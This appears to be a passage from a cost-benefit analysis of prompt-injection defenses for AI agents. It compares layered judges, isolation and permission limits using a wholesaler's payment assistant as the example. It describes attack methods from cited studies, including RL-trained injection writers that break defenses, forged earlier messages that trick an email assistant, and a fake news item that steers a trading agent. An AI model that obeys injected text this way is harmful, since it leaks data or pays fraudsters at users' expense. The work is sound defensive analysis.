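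Stacking defenses can also leave utility almost unchanged. *The Price of Safety* stacked four defenses for an agent's long-term memory and found no detectable loss of accuracy and a 4.5% increase in token use. Two of the four never blocked anything, and a third blocked 0.4% of the messages it checked. The experiment included no attacks, so it can't show whether the stack's protection justifies the extra tokens. The results suggest that the effect on accuracy and token use depends less on the number of layers than on how often they change something.

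### Layers that miss the same attacks

Developers sometimes justify a stack of defenses by multiplying the layers' miss rates, which assumes that the layers' errors are independent. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested this assumption on 560 harmful agent actions.

A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% of the actions and a language model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. But two language-model judges that each missed 10.5% together missed 5.2%, nearly five times the predicted 1.1%. Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

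ln(share missed by both) / ln(typical share missed by one)

For the two judges this is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of a layer. It reduced misses by 5.3 percentage points, instead of the 9.4 expected if the two judges missed attacks independently, which makes its break-even ratio almost 80% higher.

Improving a layer may not improve the stack either. Yang added rules that cut the rule layer's misses by 20%, but the stack of rules and judges caught nothing new, because the judges were already catching those misses. A company should therefore measure what a new layer catches that the existing ones miss. None of the actions Yang tested came from an attacker trying to get past the checks, so even the combination of rules and a judge might do much worse against one.

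Layers overlap less when they guard different attack routes. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) describes a four-layer defense for teams of agents. Signatures protect messages between agents, a sanitiser cleans tool results, permission limits block escalation, and anomaly detection looks for any remaining attacks. The defense lowered the injection success rate from 31.2% to 4.2% and increased running time by 4.7%.

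### Which attacks to count

Judged on attack success alone, CaMeL is a poor choice for someone who already uses Delimiters and ToolFilter together. Compared with that pair, it lowers task completion by 47.5 percentage points and attack success by 0.4 points. Switching is therefore worthwhile only if a successful attack causes a loss greater than about 119/q times the value of a completed task, where q is the fraction of tasks that contain an injection. If one task in 1,000 contains an injection and each task is worth $5, that threshold is about $594,000 per successful attack.

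The result is almost the opposite on TDR. The pair scores 47.9% and CaMeL scores zero, so the ratio falls to about 1/q and the threshold falls to $5,000. Melon also scores zero, and it completes more tasks than CaMeL with fewer tokens. Its ratio is about 0.6/q.

The $5,000 threshold is too low because TDR includes changes the user asked for. If a clerk requests a payment and the agent makes it correctly while ignoring an injection, the run still counts against the defense. A TDR of zero can therefore be a bad sign, since an accounts assistant with that score would never pay a bill. CaMeL changed nothing in any run, so the 27% of attacked tasks it completed must have required only reading.

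The $594,000 threshold is probably too high, because an agent can do damage without achieving the attacker's exact goal, for example by sending half of a confidential file. A deployer needs the share of attacked runs with an unauthorised change, which lies somewhere between 0.4% and 47.9% for the pair. If that share were a tenth of the TDR, the ratio would be about 10/q and the threshold about $50,000. The wholesaler could measure its own share by comparing the payee and amount of every payment in a test with what the clerk requested. Unfinished attacks may also cost less than finished ones, and would then need a lower L.

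### Paying for the last few points

The tests of CapLite and four other systems on 15 mostly small models allow a finer comparison. For each model, Xu and colleagues calculated attack success from 929 pairs of a user task and an attacker goal. They left out another 20 pairs in which the attacker only wanted a sentence to appear in the answer. The table orders four of the systems from loosest to strictest and compares each with the one before.

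| Step | Utility lost | Attack success removed | Break-even ratio | Threshold for L if q is 1 in 1,000 and V is $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense to Progent | 15.6 points | 11.8 points | 1.3/q | $6,600 |
| Progent to IPIGuard | 3.7 points | 1.7 points | 2.1/q | $10,700 |
| IPIGuard to DRIFT | 4.4 points | 1.6 points | 2.8/q | $13,900 |
| DRIFT to CapLite | 7.6 points | 1.5 points | 4.9/q | $24,700 |

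A company that would lose $12,000 from a successful attack should stop at IPIGuard, even though CapLite is better than no defense.

CapLite beats Progent when L/V exceeds 3.2/q, IPIGuard when it exceeds 3.8/q, and DRIFT when it exceeds 4.9/q. CaMeL loses slightly more utility than CapLite and lets a few attacks through, so its thresholds against the same three defenses are 4.0/q, 5.1/q and 7.8/q. Using utility under attack instead of benign utility lowers CapLite's thresholds to between 2.1/q and 3.8/q, but that measure would suit only an agent that meets an injection in nearly every task.

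These ratios are far below 181/q because the looser systems left more attacks to stop and the strict one kept more of its utility. Where injections are rare, an attack must still cost a lot to justify the last step. For the web-reading agent whose highest estimated exposure was one serious injection in 11,000 tasks, that step would be worth adding only if an attack cost more than about $270,000.

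### When the attacker trains against the defense

Some defenses appear to avoid this trade-off by stopping attacks with almost no loss of utility. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such defenses still work against an attacker that learns. The attacker is a small language model trained by reinforcement learning to write injections, with access only to the defended system's output.

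Nearly every attempt against a strong defense fails, so an attacker trained in the standard way settles on whatever wording worked first. PISmith rewards varied attempts while successes are rare and gives those successes more weight in training. Against an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, an attacker with standard training succeeded on 5% of single attempts, while PISmith succeeded on 87% after training on 100 examples from one dataset.

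Yin and colleagues then attacked seven other defenses and easily broke the ones that kept utility high. The defenses that resisted had lost much of their utility because they blocked harmless text along with the attacks.

That experiment tested a 4-billion-parameter model on question answering, document retrieval and long texts, so it doesn't show how much utility an agent would lose. But the attacker, PISmith, also works on agents. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded against GPT-5-nano at most 2% of the time, while PISmith succeeded on 24% of single attempts, and on 52% after training on more varied tasks.

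A defense may yet reach the empty corner of the chart, where utility and robustness are both high. SecPO, the training method covered earlier, kept an agent's benign utility at about 90% while an adaptive search attack succeeded in 9% of cases. PISmith shows that seven defenses failed to combine utility and robustness, but it doesn't show that no defense can.

### Two arguments that the trade-off is unavoidable

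Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, offer a computer-checked proof about wrappers, which rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. Let f(x) be a score for how dangerous the model's response to prompt x would be, and call x safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ. The wrapper replaces x with D(x). Three properties would be desirable:

- Continuity: similar prompts get similar rewrites.
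- Utility preservation: D(x) = x for every safe prompt.
- Completeness: f(D(x)) is below τ for every prompt.

The theorem shows that no wrapper can have all three properties if the danger score f is continuous, some prompts are safe and some unsafe, and the space of prompts is connected, meaning all in one piece. Suppose prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each prompt's danger score is the number itself, and the threshold τ is 0.5. The wrapper has to leave 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged because they are safe. Since the wrapper is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, and 0.5 isn't below the threshold.

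The basic theorem therefore proves that one prompt, exactly on the borderline, gets through, which is harmless if a borderline response is harmless. A stronger version proves that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe, but only if the danger score rises faster near the borderline than the wrapper can lower it.

Real defenses can escape the continuity assumption more easily than the others. In the example, a wrapper could leave everything below 0.5 alone and replace everything else with 0. That wrapper preserves utility and is complete, but it is discontinuous at 0.5. Any filter that blocks emails above a certain score is discontinuous in the same way, and Bhatt and colleagues say their theorems don't cover such filters. They mapped 82 kinds of prompts given to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 66 of them unsafe. A set of discontinuous defenses left 55 unsafe when they could move a prompt only one step on the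 map, and none when they could move it eight.

Text isn't continuous, so the paper includes a version of its proof for finite sets of prompts. In this version, a wrapper that is complete and preserves utility must turn two different prompts into the same one, which loses no utility if one of them was an attack. The proof doesn't cover training, changes to the agent's design, checks on its actions or human review, so it gives no reason to expect isolation or permission limits to reduce utility.

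A real filter loses utility mostly because it can't tell which prompts are safe. The trilemma doesn't address this problem, but a proof by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian does. It considers an honest request and a forged one that the agent can't tell apart after all its checks. The chance of obeying the forgery and the chance of refusing the honest request add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or higher. Unlike the trilemma, this result holds for any design in which such a pair exists, including isolation and approval by a human who has no further information.

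In their experiments, false context easily fooled current models. They told an email assistant to summarise messages without replying, then had another model write emails to make it reply. With up to 45 tries per scenario, the attacker succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.7% for unrefined emails. It usually quoted a forged earlier message in which the user seemed to give permission.

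The information need not be identical in that case, because an assistant that could search the user's sent mail could check whether the quoted message was real. In another of their experiments, which involved no such check, GPT-5.4 sent unauthorised external emails in 34% of scenarios. Once the user added that external messages needed approval, it sent none and still completed the authorised work. Many of today's failures therefore come from missing checks or vague instructions, and fixing them need not reduce utility.

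Even where two situations really are identical, the theorem doesn't measure the loss from the ambiguity. Suppose one payment task in 200 includes a note about new bank details, one note in 50 is forged, and paying a forger costs $4,000. Obeying every note loses an average of $80 per note, while refusing them all gives up about $4.90 of work per note. A four-minute call to the supplier's number on file shows whether the note is genuine and costs $2 of the clerk's time. This averages one cent per task across all payment tasks.

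### Better models make extra layers worth less

Adding a layer to a model that already resists most attacks lowers utility as much as adding it to a more vulnerable model, but prevents fewer losses. Chen, Li and colleagues ran the Delimiters and ToolFilter pair on two further models, and it lowered benign utility by 15 points on both. On Qwen-Max, it cut attack success from 12.5% to 0.4%, for a break-even ratio of 1.2/q. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only 0.8% of attacks succeeded without the defenses. The pair stopped those too, but the ratio was 19/q. In the running example, this raises the threshold from about $6,200 to $94,000. Because the 0.8% is based on two successes in 240 runs, the $94,000 threshold could be as low as $25,000.

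A company that upgrades its model should therefore repeat the calculation for every layer it already has, and may find that some are no longer worth keeping. The result depends on which attackers it expects. For example, a layer might lower utility by 5 points and stop every attack. In Gray Swan's September benchmark, 0.4% of single attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded, and at that rate the layer is worth having only if a successful attack would cost the company more than $62,500. The strongest automated attacker in Anthropic's coding tests succeeded on 91% of attempts against the same model, and at that rate the threshold is $275.

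### Cutting permissions instead

The expected loss is a product, so halving L saves as much as halving a. A permission cut that lowers L from L₀ to L₁ pays when

V × (U₀ − U₁) < q × a × (L₀ − L₁)

Cutting permissions is the better choice when a large share of L comes from something the agent rarely needs to do. In the wholesaler's list, a limit on payments to recently changed accounts reduced L from $6,214 to about $2,400. Suppose the clerk has to make 1% of payments by hand as a result, which costs 5 cents per task. With one injection in 1,000 tasks and an attack success rate of 30%, the limit saves $1.14 per task, or $1.09 after the clerk's work. Isolation saves $1.55 but costs 50 cents in lost work, which leaves $1.05.

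Once the limit is in place, isolation saves only 60 cents per task, so its net benefit drops from $1.05 to 10 cents. A slightly larger loss of utility would wipe out that benefit. The wholesaler should add the cheap limit first, then check whether isolation still pays.

A more resistant model also reduces the value of permission cuts. At an attack success rate *a* of 0.4%, the payment limit saves 1.5 cents on average and costs 5. It saves more than it costs only if *a* is above about 1.3%. But the estimate of *a* is much less reliable than the limit. The same pair of defenses let through 0.4% of fixed attacks and 8% of tailored ones, while ordinary software can enforce a $20,000 limit however skilled the attacker is. A company that is unsure which attacker it faces, or that couldn't survive the largest loss, has reason to pay a few cents for the limit even if it costs more than it saves on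 average.

How much utility an agent loses to a permission cut depends on who chooses the permissions. ToolFilter has a model pick the tools for each task. Used alone, it lowered benign utility on AgentDojo from 80% to 52.5%, but on DTap, another benchmark, it caused no measured loss and used a quarter of the tokens. HOL's *Prompt Injection Defense in 2026*, a guide from a company that sells agent security software, recommends applying least privilege separately to each session, but acknowledges that this takes more work than a fixed list. A list written by hand by the designer can be enough for an assistant that does the same few jobs every day.

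Cutting permissions helps least when the harmful action needs the same permission as the useful one. An injection that adds $900 to a regular supplier's bill uses the permission the assistant needs for every payment. A payment limit low enough to block the inflated bill would also block most genuine bills, so the wholesaler would have to lower *a* instead, for example by checking each amount against the purchase order.

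## A worked estimate for one agent

The wholesaler is choosing between three versions of its accounts assistant:

- a robust model alone
- the same model with two light defenses, which mark text from outside and limit the tools available for each task
- the same model with isolation

The assistant also files invoices and answers suppliers' questions, so its average task is worth less than the $5 assumed earlier for a payment. The average task saves eight minutes of the clerk's time, worth $4.

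The net value per task is U × V − q × a × L. An attack counts as successful here only if it steals money, so q covers only injections that aim at a payment, and the estimate ignores smaller harms such as a misleading summary. L is therefore far above the $6,214 average from the earlier list of outcomes. It is $50,000, the median theft in business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as a supplier to redirect a payment. That figure comes from Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026), which analyses 38,181 paid cyber insurance claims in the United States.

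In the table, "measured" means someone recorded the quantity directly, though never for the wholesaler's assistant. "Inferred" means measurements of something similar suggest the value, and "assumed" means no data support it.

| Input | Value | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | $4 | Assumed | Eight minutes of a clerk's time at $30 an hour |
| L | $50,000 | Measured for invoice fraud by people | Median theft in insurance claims |
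| U, model alone | 85% | Inferred | Capable undefended agents complete 80% to 90% of AgentDojo tasks |
| U, light defenses | 80% | Inferred | The Delimiters and ToolFilter pair lost 2.5 points in one sample and 8.8 in a larger one |
| U, isolation | 65% | Inferred | Published losses range from almost none to more than half of the tasks |
| a, model alone | 2% | Inferred | Between 0.4% for single fixed attempts on Claude Opus 5 and 9% for an adaptive attack on SecPO |
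| a, light defenses | 0.4% | Measured on a different model | One success in 240 fixed attacks |
| a, isolation | 0.05% | Assumed | Confirming it would take about 6,000 scenarios without a success |
| q | 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100 | Assumed | Three cases to compare |

Evidence from web scans and mailboxes suggests the lowest of these exposure rates, or an even lower one. The two higher rates would fit a company that fraudsters specifically target.

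Running costs are small enough to ignore. The light pair uses fewer tokens than running the agent with no defense, although Chen, Li and colleagues found that the average task time rose from 15 seconds to 23. CaMeL's extra tokens would add about five cents per task at the prices assumed earlier.

### Where the best choice changes

| Share of tasks with an injection | Model alone | Light defenses | Isolation |
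|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | **$3.30** | $3.18 | $2.60 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2.40 | **$3.00** | $2.58 |
| 1 in 100 | −$6.60 | $1.20 | **$2.35** |

Each version is best at one of the three rates. The exact switching points come from writing the net value of each version in terms of q:

- Model alone: $3.40 − $1,000 × q
- Light defenses: $3.20 − $200 × q
- Isolation: $2.60 − $25 × q

Adding the light defenses gives up 20 cents of work and saves $800 × q, so it pays when q is above 0.20 / 800 = 0.00025, or one task in 4,000. Moving from the light defenses to isolation gives up another 60 cents and saves another $175 × q, so it pays when q is above 0.60 / 175 = 0.0034, or about one task in 290. The isolated assistant is worth more than no assistant until about one task in ten contains an injection.

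At one injection in 1,000 tasks, isolation is worth about 18 cents more per task than the model alone. A company that compared only those two would choose isolation and miss the light defenses, which are worth 42 cents more per task than isolation, or about $8,500 a year over 20,000 tasks.

### Changing L, U and a

Because q and L appear only as a product, doubling L halves both switching points.

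| Loss per successful attack | Light defenses pay above | Isolation pays above |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 in 800 | 1 in 58 |
| $50,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 290 |
| $250,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,460 |
| $1,000,000 | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 5,800 |

The utility of the isolated assistant is harder to estimate. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, hid the untrusted parts of web pages from agents, which could learn about the hidden text only through schema-restricted answers from a separate model. On ten test websites, the agents completed as many tasks as before, including those that depended on hidden text, and the cost per task rose by 5% to 84%. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports much worse results for Progent, the policy-based defense, on agents under attack.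 Task completion fell from 56.3% to 28.5% in an office setting and from 47.5% to 20.8% in a messaging setting, and the defended agents needed about 15 times as many model calls.

At one injection in 1,000 tasks, isolation matches the light defenses if it keeps utility at about 76%. If isolation halved the model's utility to 42.5%, it would be worth using only if injections occurred more often than about once in 117 tasks.

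The attack success rate for the light defenses is also uncertain. If one task in 1,000 contains an injection, isolation is the better choice when that rate is above 1.25%, and one success in 240 attacks can't rule out a rate that high. At the 8% that Chen, Li and colleagues measured with tailored attacks, the assistant would lose 80 cents per task. The 8% is probably too high here because their agent used a less robust model than the wholesaler's, but a test with fixed attacks can't show by how much.

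### Replacing the typical loss with a skewed distribution

The $50,000 figure is a median, but the formula needs an average. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3, 2026) reports 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025 and $3 billion in losses, or about $121,000 per complaint. The average is much higher than the median because a few thefts are very large, and Verizon's data include occasional cases of $10 million.

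A lognormal distribution, a common model for losses that are usually moderate but sometimes huge, can match both this median and this average. The fit is approximate because the two figures describe different groups of victims. Verizon's median also excludes claims that paid nothing, which raises it, and losses that no policy covered, which lowers it. In this distribution, one theft in ten exceeds about $275,000. The largest 5% average about $910,000 each and account for 38% of the money stolen.

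With an average loss of $121,000 and one injection in 1,000 tasks, the model alone is worth $0.98 per task, the light defenses $2.72 and isolation $2.54. The light defenses are still best, but their lead over isolation has shrunk from 42 cents to 18. The switching points move to one injection in 9,700 tasks, below which the model alone is best, and one in 710, above which isolation is best.

Suppose a theft of more than $500,000 would bankrupt the wholesaler. About 4% of thefts are that large. If the wholesaler handles 20,000 tasks a year, it can expect such a theft about once in 60 years with the model alone, once in 300 with the light defenses and once in 2,400 with isolation. Choosing isolation over the light defenses lowers average net value by about $3,500 a year, which is reasonable if bankruptcy would destroy more than about $1.2 million of business value on top of the stolen money.

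A payment limit would remove the same danger at a lower cost. If the bank capped the total theft from any one attack at $100,000, the average theft would fall to about $55,000, close to the original estimate. Some companies already have a natural limit because, as Verizon points out, a fraudster can take no more at one time than the redirected invoices are worth.

### When attackers respond to a profitable target

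So far q has been the same for all three versions, but an exposure rate measured with one set of defenses may not hold after the company removes them. Suppose the wholesaler runs the light defenses, finds one injection in 5,000 tasks and removes the defenses because that rate is below the first switching point. If q stayed the same, the wholesaler would gain four cents per task. But each injection is now five times as likely to succeed. If that attracts five times as many attacks, q rises to one in 1,000 and the net value per task is $2.40 instead of $3.16.

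A single persistent fraudster can matter more than the average rate. Ebel and Mitra model an attacker who keeps trying as long as another attempt is worth its cost. Suppose one fraudster a year targets the wholesaler, stands to gain $50,000 and pays $35 per attempt. In the SecPO tests, Chen and colleagues found that successful attacks cost an average of $34.90 against their hardened model and $5.92 without their training method. The table assumes 20,000 tasks a year and no other attacks.

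| Version | Attempts the fraudster would make | Chance of a theft | Net value per task | Net value if the company notices one failure in ten and blocks the sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 166 | 97% | $0.99 | $2.98 |
| Light defenses | 435 | 83% | $1.14 | $3.10 |
| Isolation | 0 | 0% | $2.60 | $2.60 |

If nobody notices the failed attempts, the light defenses mostly make the fraudster try more often, and isolation is easily the best choice. An attempt against the isolated assistant has an expected gain of $25, less than its cost, so the fraudster doesn't start. If the wholesaler notices even one failure in ten, the light defenses are best again. The table probably overstates the chances of a theft, because real attempts are not independent. At $1 per attempt, even isolation wouldn't deter the fraudster, but the best attack would take about 6,400 emails, which an accounts department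 would be very unlikely to miss.

One company's defenses have little effect on attackers who target many companies at once. In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a false news item made a trading agent place orders worth about $16,000, most of its $20,000 in buying power. The item cost less than a cent to write, and the attacker's estimated profit was $10 per agent that read it. Attacks on assistants like the wholesaler's could therefore become more common just because more companies use such assistants.

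### Isolating only the riskiest tasks

The isolated assistant's 65% utility is an average over all its tasks, and isolation may affect some kinds of task much more than others. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a command line for agents that labels data as trusted or untrusted, records who may read it, and blocks actions that the labels show could be unsafe. Without human approvals, the agent using it completed 59% of its runs on office tasks, compared with 94% for an undefended agent. It completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and all 6 that combined untrusted text with public data. Almost all the loss came from tasks that combined untrusted text with confidential data, where it completed 6 of 27 runs.

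Those 27 runs cover only nine tasks, and the danger was mostly a leak rather than a theft. The wholesaler can still sort its work in a similar way. Suppose 30% of its tasks require the assistant to read outside text and make a payment. For the other 70%, such as filing invoices and answering questions, the wholesaler removes the payment tool. The assistant completes as many of these tasks as before, and a successful injection in one of them now costs at most $1,000. The table assumes injections are equally common in both groups.

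| Approach | q = 1 in 10,000 | q = 1 in 1,000 | q = 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single version for all tasks | $3.30 | $3.00 | $2.35 |
| Isolate payment tasks, if isolation spoils all kinds of task equally | $3.16 | $3.14 | $2.95 |
| Isolate payment tasks, if isolation spoils only those | $2.60 | $2.58 | $2.39 |
| Put the light defenses on payment tasks | $3.33 | $3.27 | $2.60 |

If isolation causes failures equally often in all kinds of task, the wholesaler gains 60 cents per task at the highest exposure rate by confining it to payment tasks. *Flowsh*'s results suggest that isolation might cause failures only in payment tasks. In that case, confining it to them gains almost nothing, because it was doing no harm elsewhere, and the agent would complete only about 18% of them. The wholesaler would then do better with the light defenses on payment tasks, even at one injection in 100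 tasks. At the two lower rates, most of the benefit of splitting the tasks into groups comes from taking the payment tool away from tasks that don't need it.

Approvals could recover many of the lost payment tasks. The agent in *Flowsh* completed 21 of the 27 difficult runs when it could ask for approval, making about 2.5 requests per completed run. But Kim and colleagues used an ideal approver who refused every attack, and a clerk would miss some.

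Software has to enforce the split, because a hijacked assistant could otherwise treat a filing task as a payment. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) describes a method that shows the agent a high-risk tool only when the task needs it and a record authorises its use. The protection fails if an attacker can write that record, so an email saying "payment approved" must not count as authorisation.

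The wholesaler could also divide the payment tasks by how much the clerk leaves the assistant to decide. In *AutoDojo* (2026), attacks on an undefended banking agent succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, 23.2% in an intermediate group and 13.9% when the request specified everything. "Pay Harlow $412.50" is therefore safer than "deal with whatever Harlow has sent". Isolation may make the second request impossible to carry out. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) gives the example of reading incoming emails and completing every action item in them, where the untrusted text supplies the tasks. The clerk should probably keep doing that kind of work.

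Finer groups are useful only if their risks differ. Xu, Dai and colleagues prove that extra information about a task improves its insurance price only if tasks that previously looked the same have different expected claims.

### What a better estimate of q is worth

The wholesaler could study its exposure before choosing a version for all its tasks. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that q is one in 10,000, a 40% chance that it is one in 1,000 and a 10% chance that it is one in 100. Averaged over these probabilities, the model alone is worth $1.95 per task, the light defenses $2.91 and isolation $2.56, so the wholesaler should choose the light defenses if it learns nothing more.

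If it could learn the true rate first, it would choose the best version in each case, for an average of

0.5 × $3.30 + 0.4 × $3.00 + 0.1 × $2.35 = $3.09

Perfect information is therefore worth about 17.5 cents per task, or $3,500 a year. Two-thirds of this comes from the 10% chance that attacks are common, because keeping the light defenses in that case would cost $1.15 per task.

A real study is imperfect but can capture much of this value. Suppose the wholesaler checks every outside text in 1,000 tasks, about two and a half weeks of the agent's work, and switches to isolation if it finds five or more injections. It would find at least five 97% of the time if q were one in 100, and less than 1% of the time if q were one in 1,000. The study is worth about 11 cents per task, or $2,200 a year, as long as it detects nearly all injections.

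Finding no injections in 1,000 tasks would not justify removing the light defenses. There would still be too great a chance that q is one in 1,000, in which case removing them would cost 60 cents per task, while removing them correctly would gain only 12 cents. With these starting probabilities, the wholesaler would need to see about 1,540 tasks in a row without an injection before removing the defenses, and would also have to believe that removing them wouldn't attract more attacks.

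The isolated assistant's utility may be easier to measure than q. Suppose it is equally likely to be 45%, 65% or 85%. Finding out which is worth about 15 cents per task, nearly as much as knowing q exactly, because isolation would be the best choice if utility were 85%. The wholesaler can measure utility by running the isolated assistant on a few hundred past tasks, without waiting for an attack.

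### Steps for another deployer

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks by multiplying counterparts of q, a and L. Another deployer could combine their approach with the calculation above:

1. Decide what counts as a successful attack, and use the same definition for q, a and L.
2. Remove any permission that a group of tasks doesn't need, then treat each remaining group separately.
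3. Choose a few configurations to compare, including one with no agent.
4. Run each configuration on at least 200 past tasks, and count silent errors as well as visible failures.
5. Test each configuration with attacks tailored to it, and record the upper limit for a as well as the observed rate.
6. Give q and L a most likely value and a plausible range, as Murray and colleagues do, instead of a single number.
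7. Calculate the switching points. If the whole range for q lies between two of them, a better estimate would not change the decision.
8. If the range includes a switching point, work out what a study would be worth and spend no more than that.
9. Simulate many possible years by drawing values from the ranges, and check how often the company would suffer a loss it couldn't survive.

The deployer should repeat the calculation after certain changes. The table shows how four of them would affect the wholesaler if it started with the light defenses on all tasks and one injection in 1,000.

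| Change | Model alone | Light defenses | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.40 | **$3.00** | $2.58 |
| A new model cuts every attack success rate to a fifth | **$3.20** | $3.16 | $2.60 |
| A new tool raises L to $400,000 | −$4.60 | $1.60 | **$2.40** |
| Observed attacks rise to one task in 200 | −$1.60 | $2.20 | **$2.48** |
| A new isolation design completes 80% of tasks | $2.40 | $3.00 | **$3.18** |

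The new tool is the easiest of these to overlook. Someone may let the assistant edit supplier records to save the clerk a few minutes without checking whether its defenses are still appropriate. The wholesaler should redo the calculation before approving any new permission, and should decide in advance how many observed injections will trigger a review, such as five in 1,000 tasks.

Isolation designs are also improving. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes one that lets the model reading untrusted text call tools, but restricts which calls it may make after reading it. When both designs enforced their policies, this one completed about twice as many of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks as CaMeL. A company that rejected isolation because of CaMeL's results should test newer designs on its own tasks.
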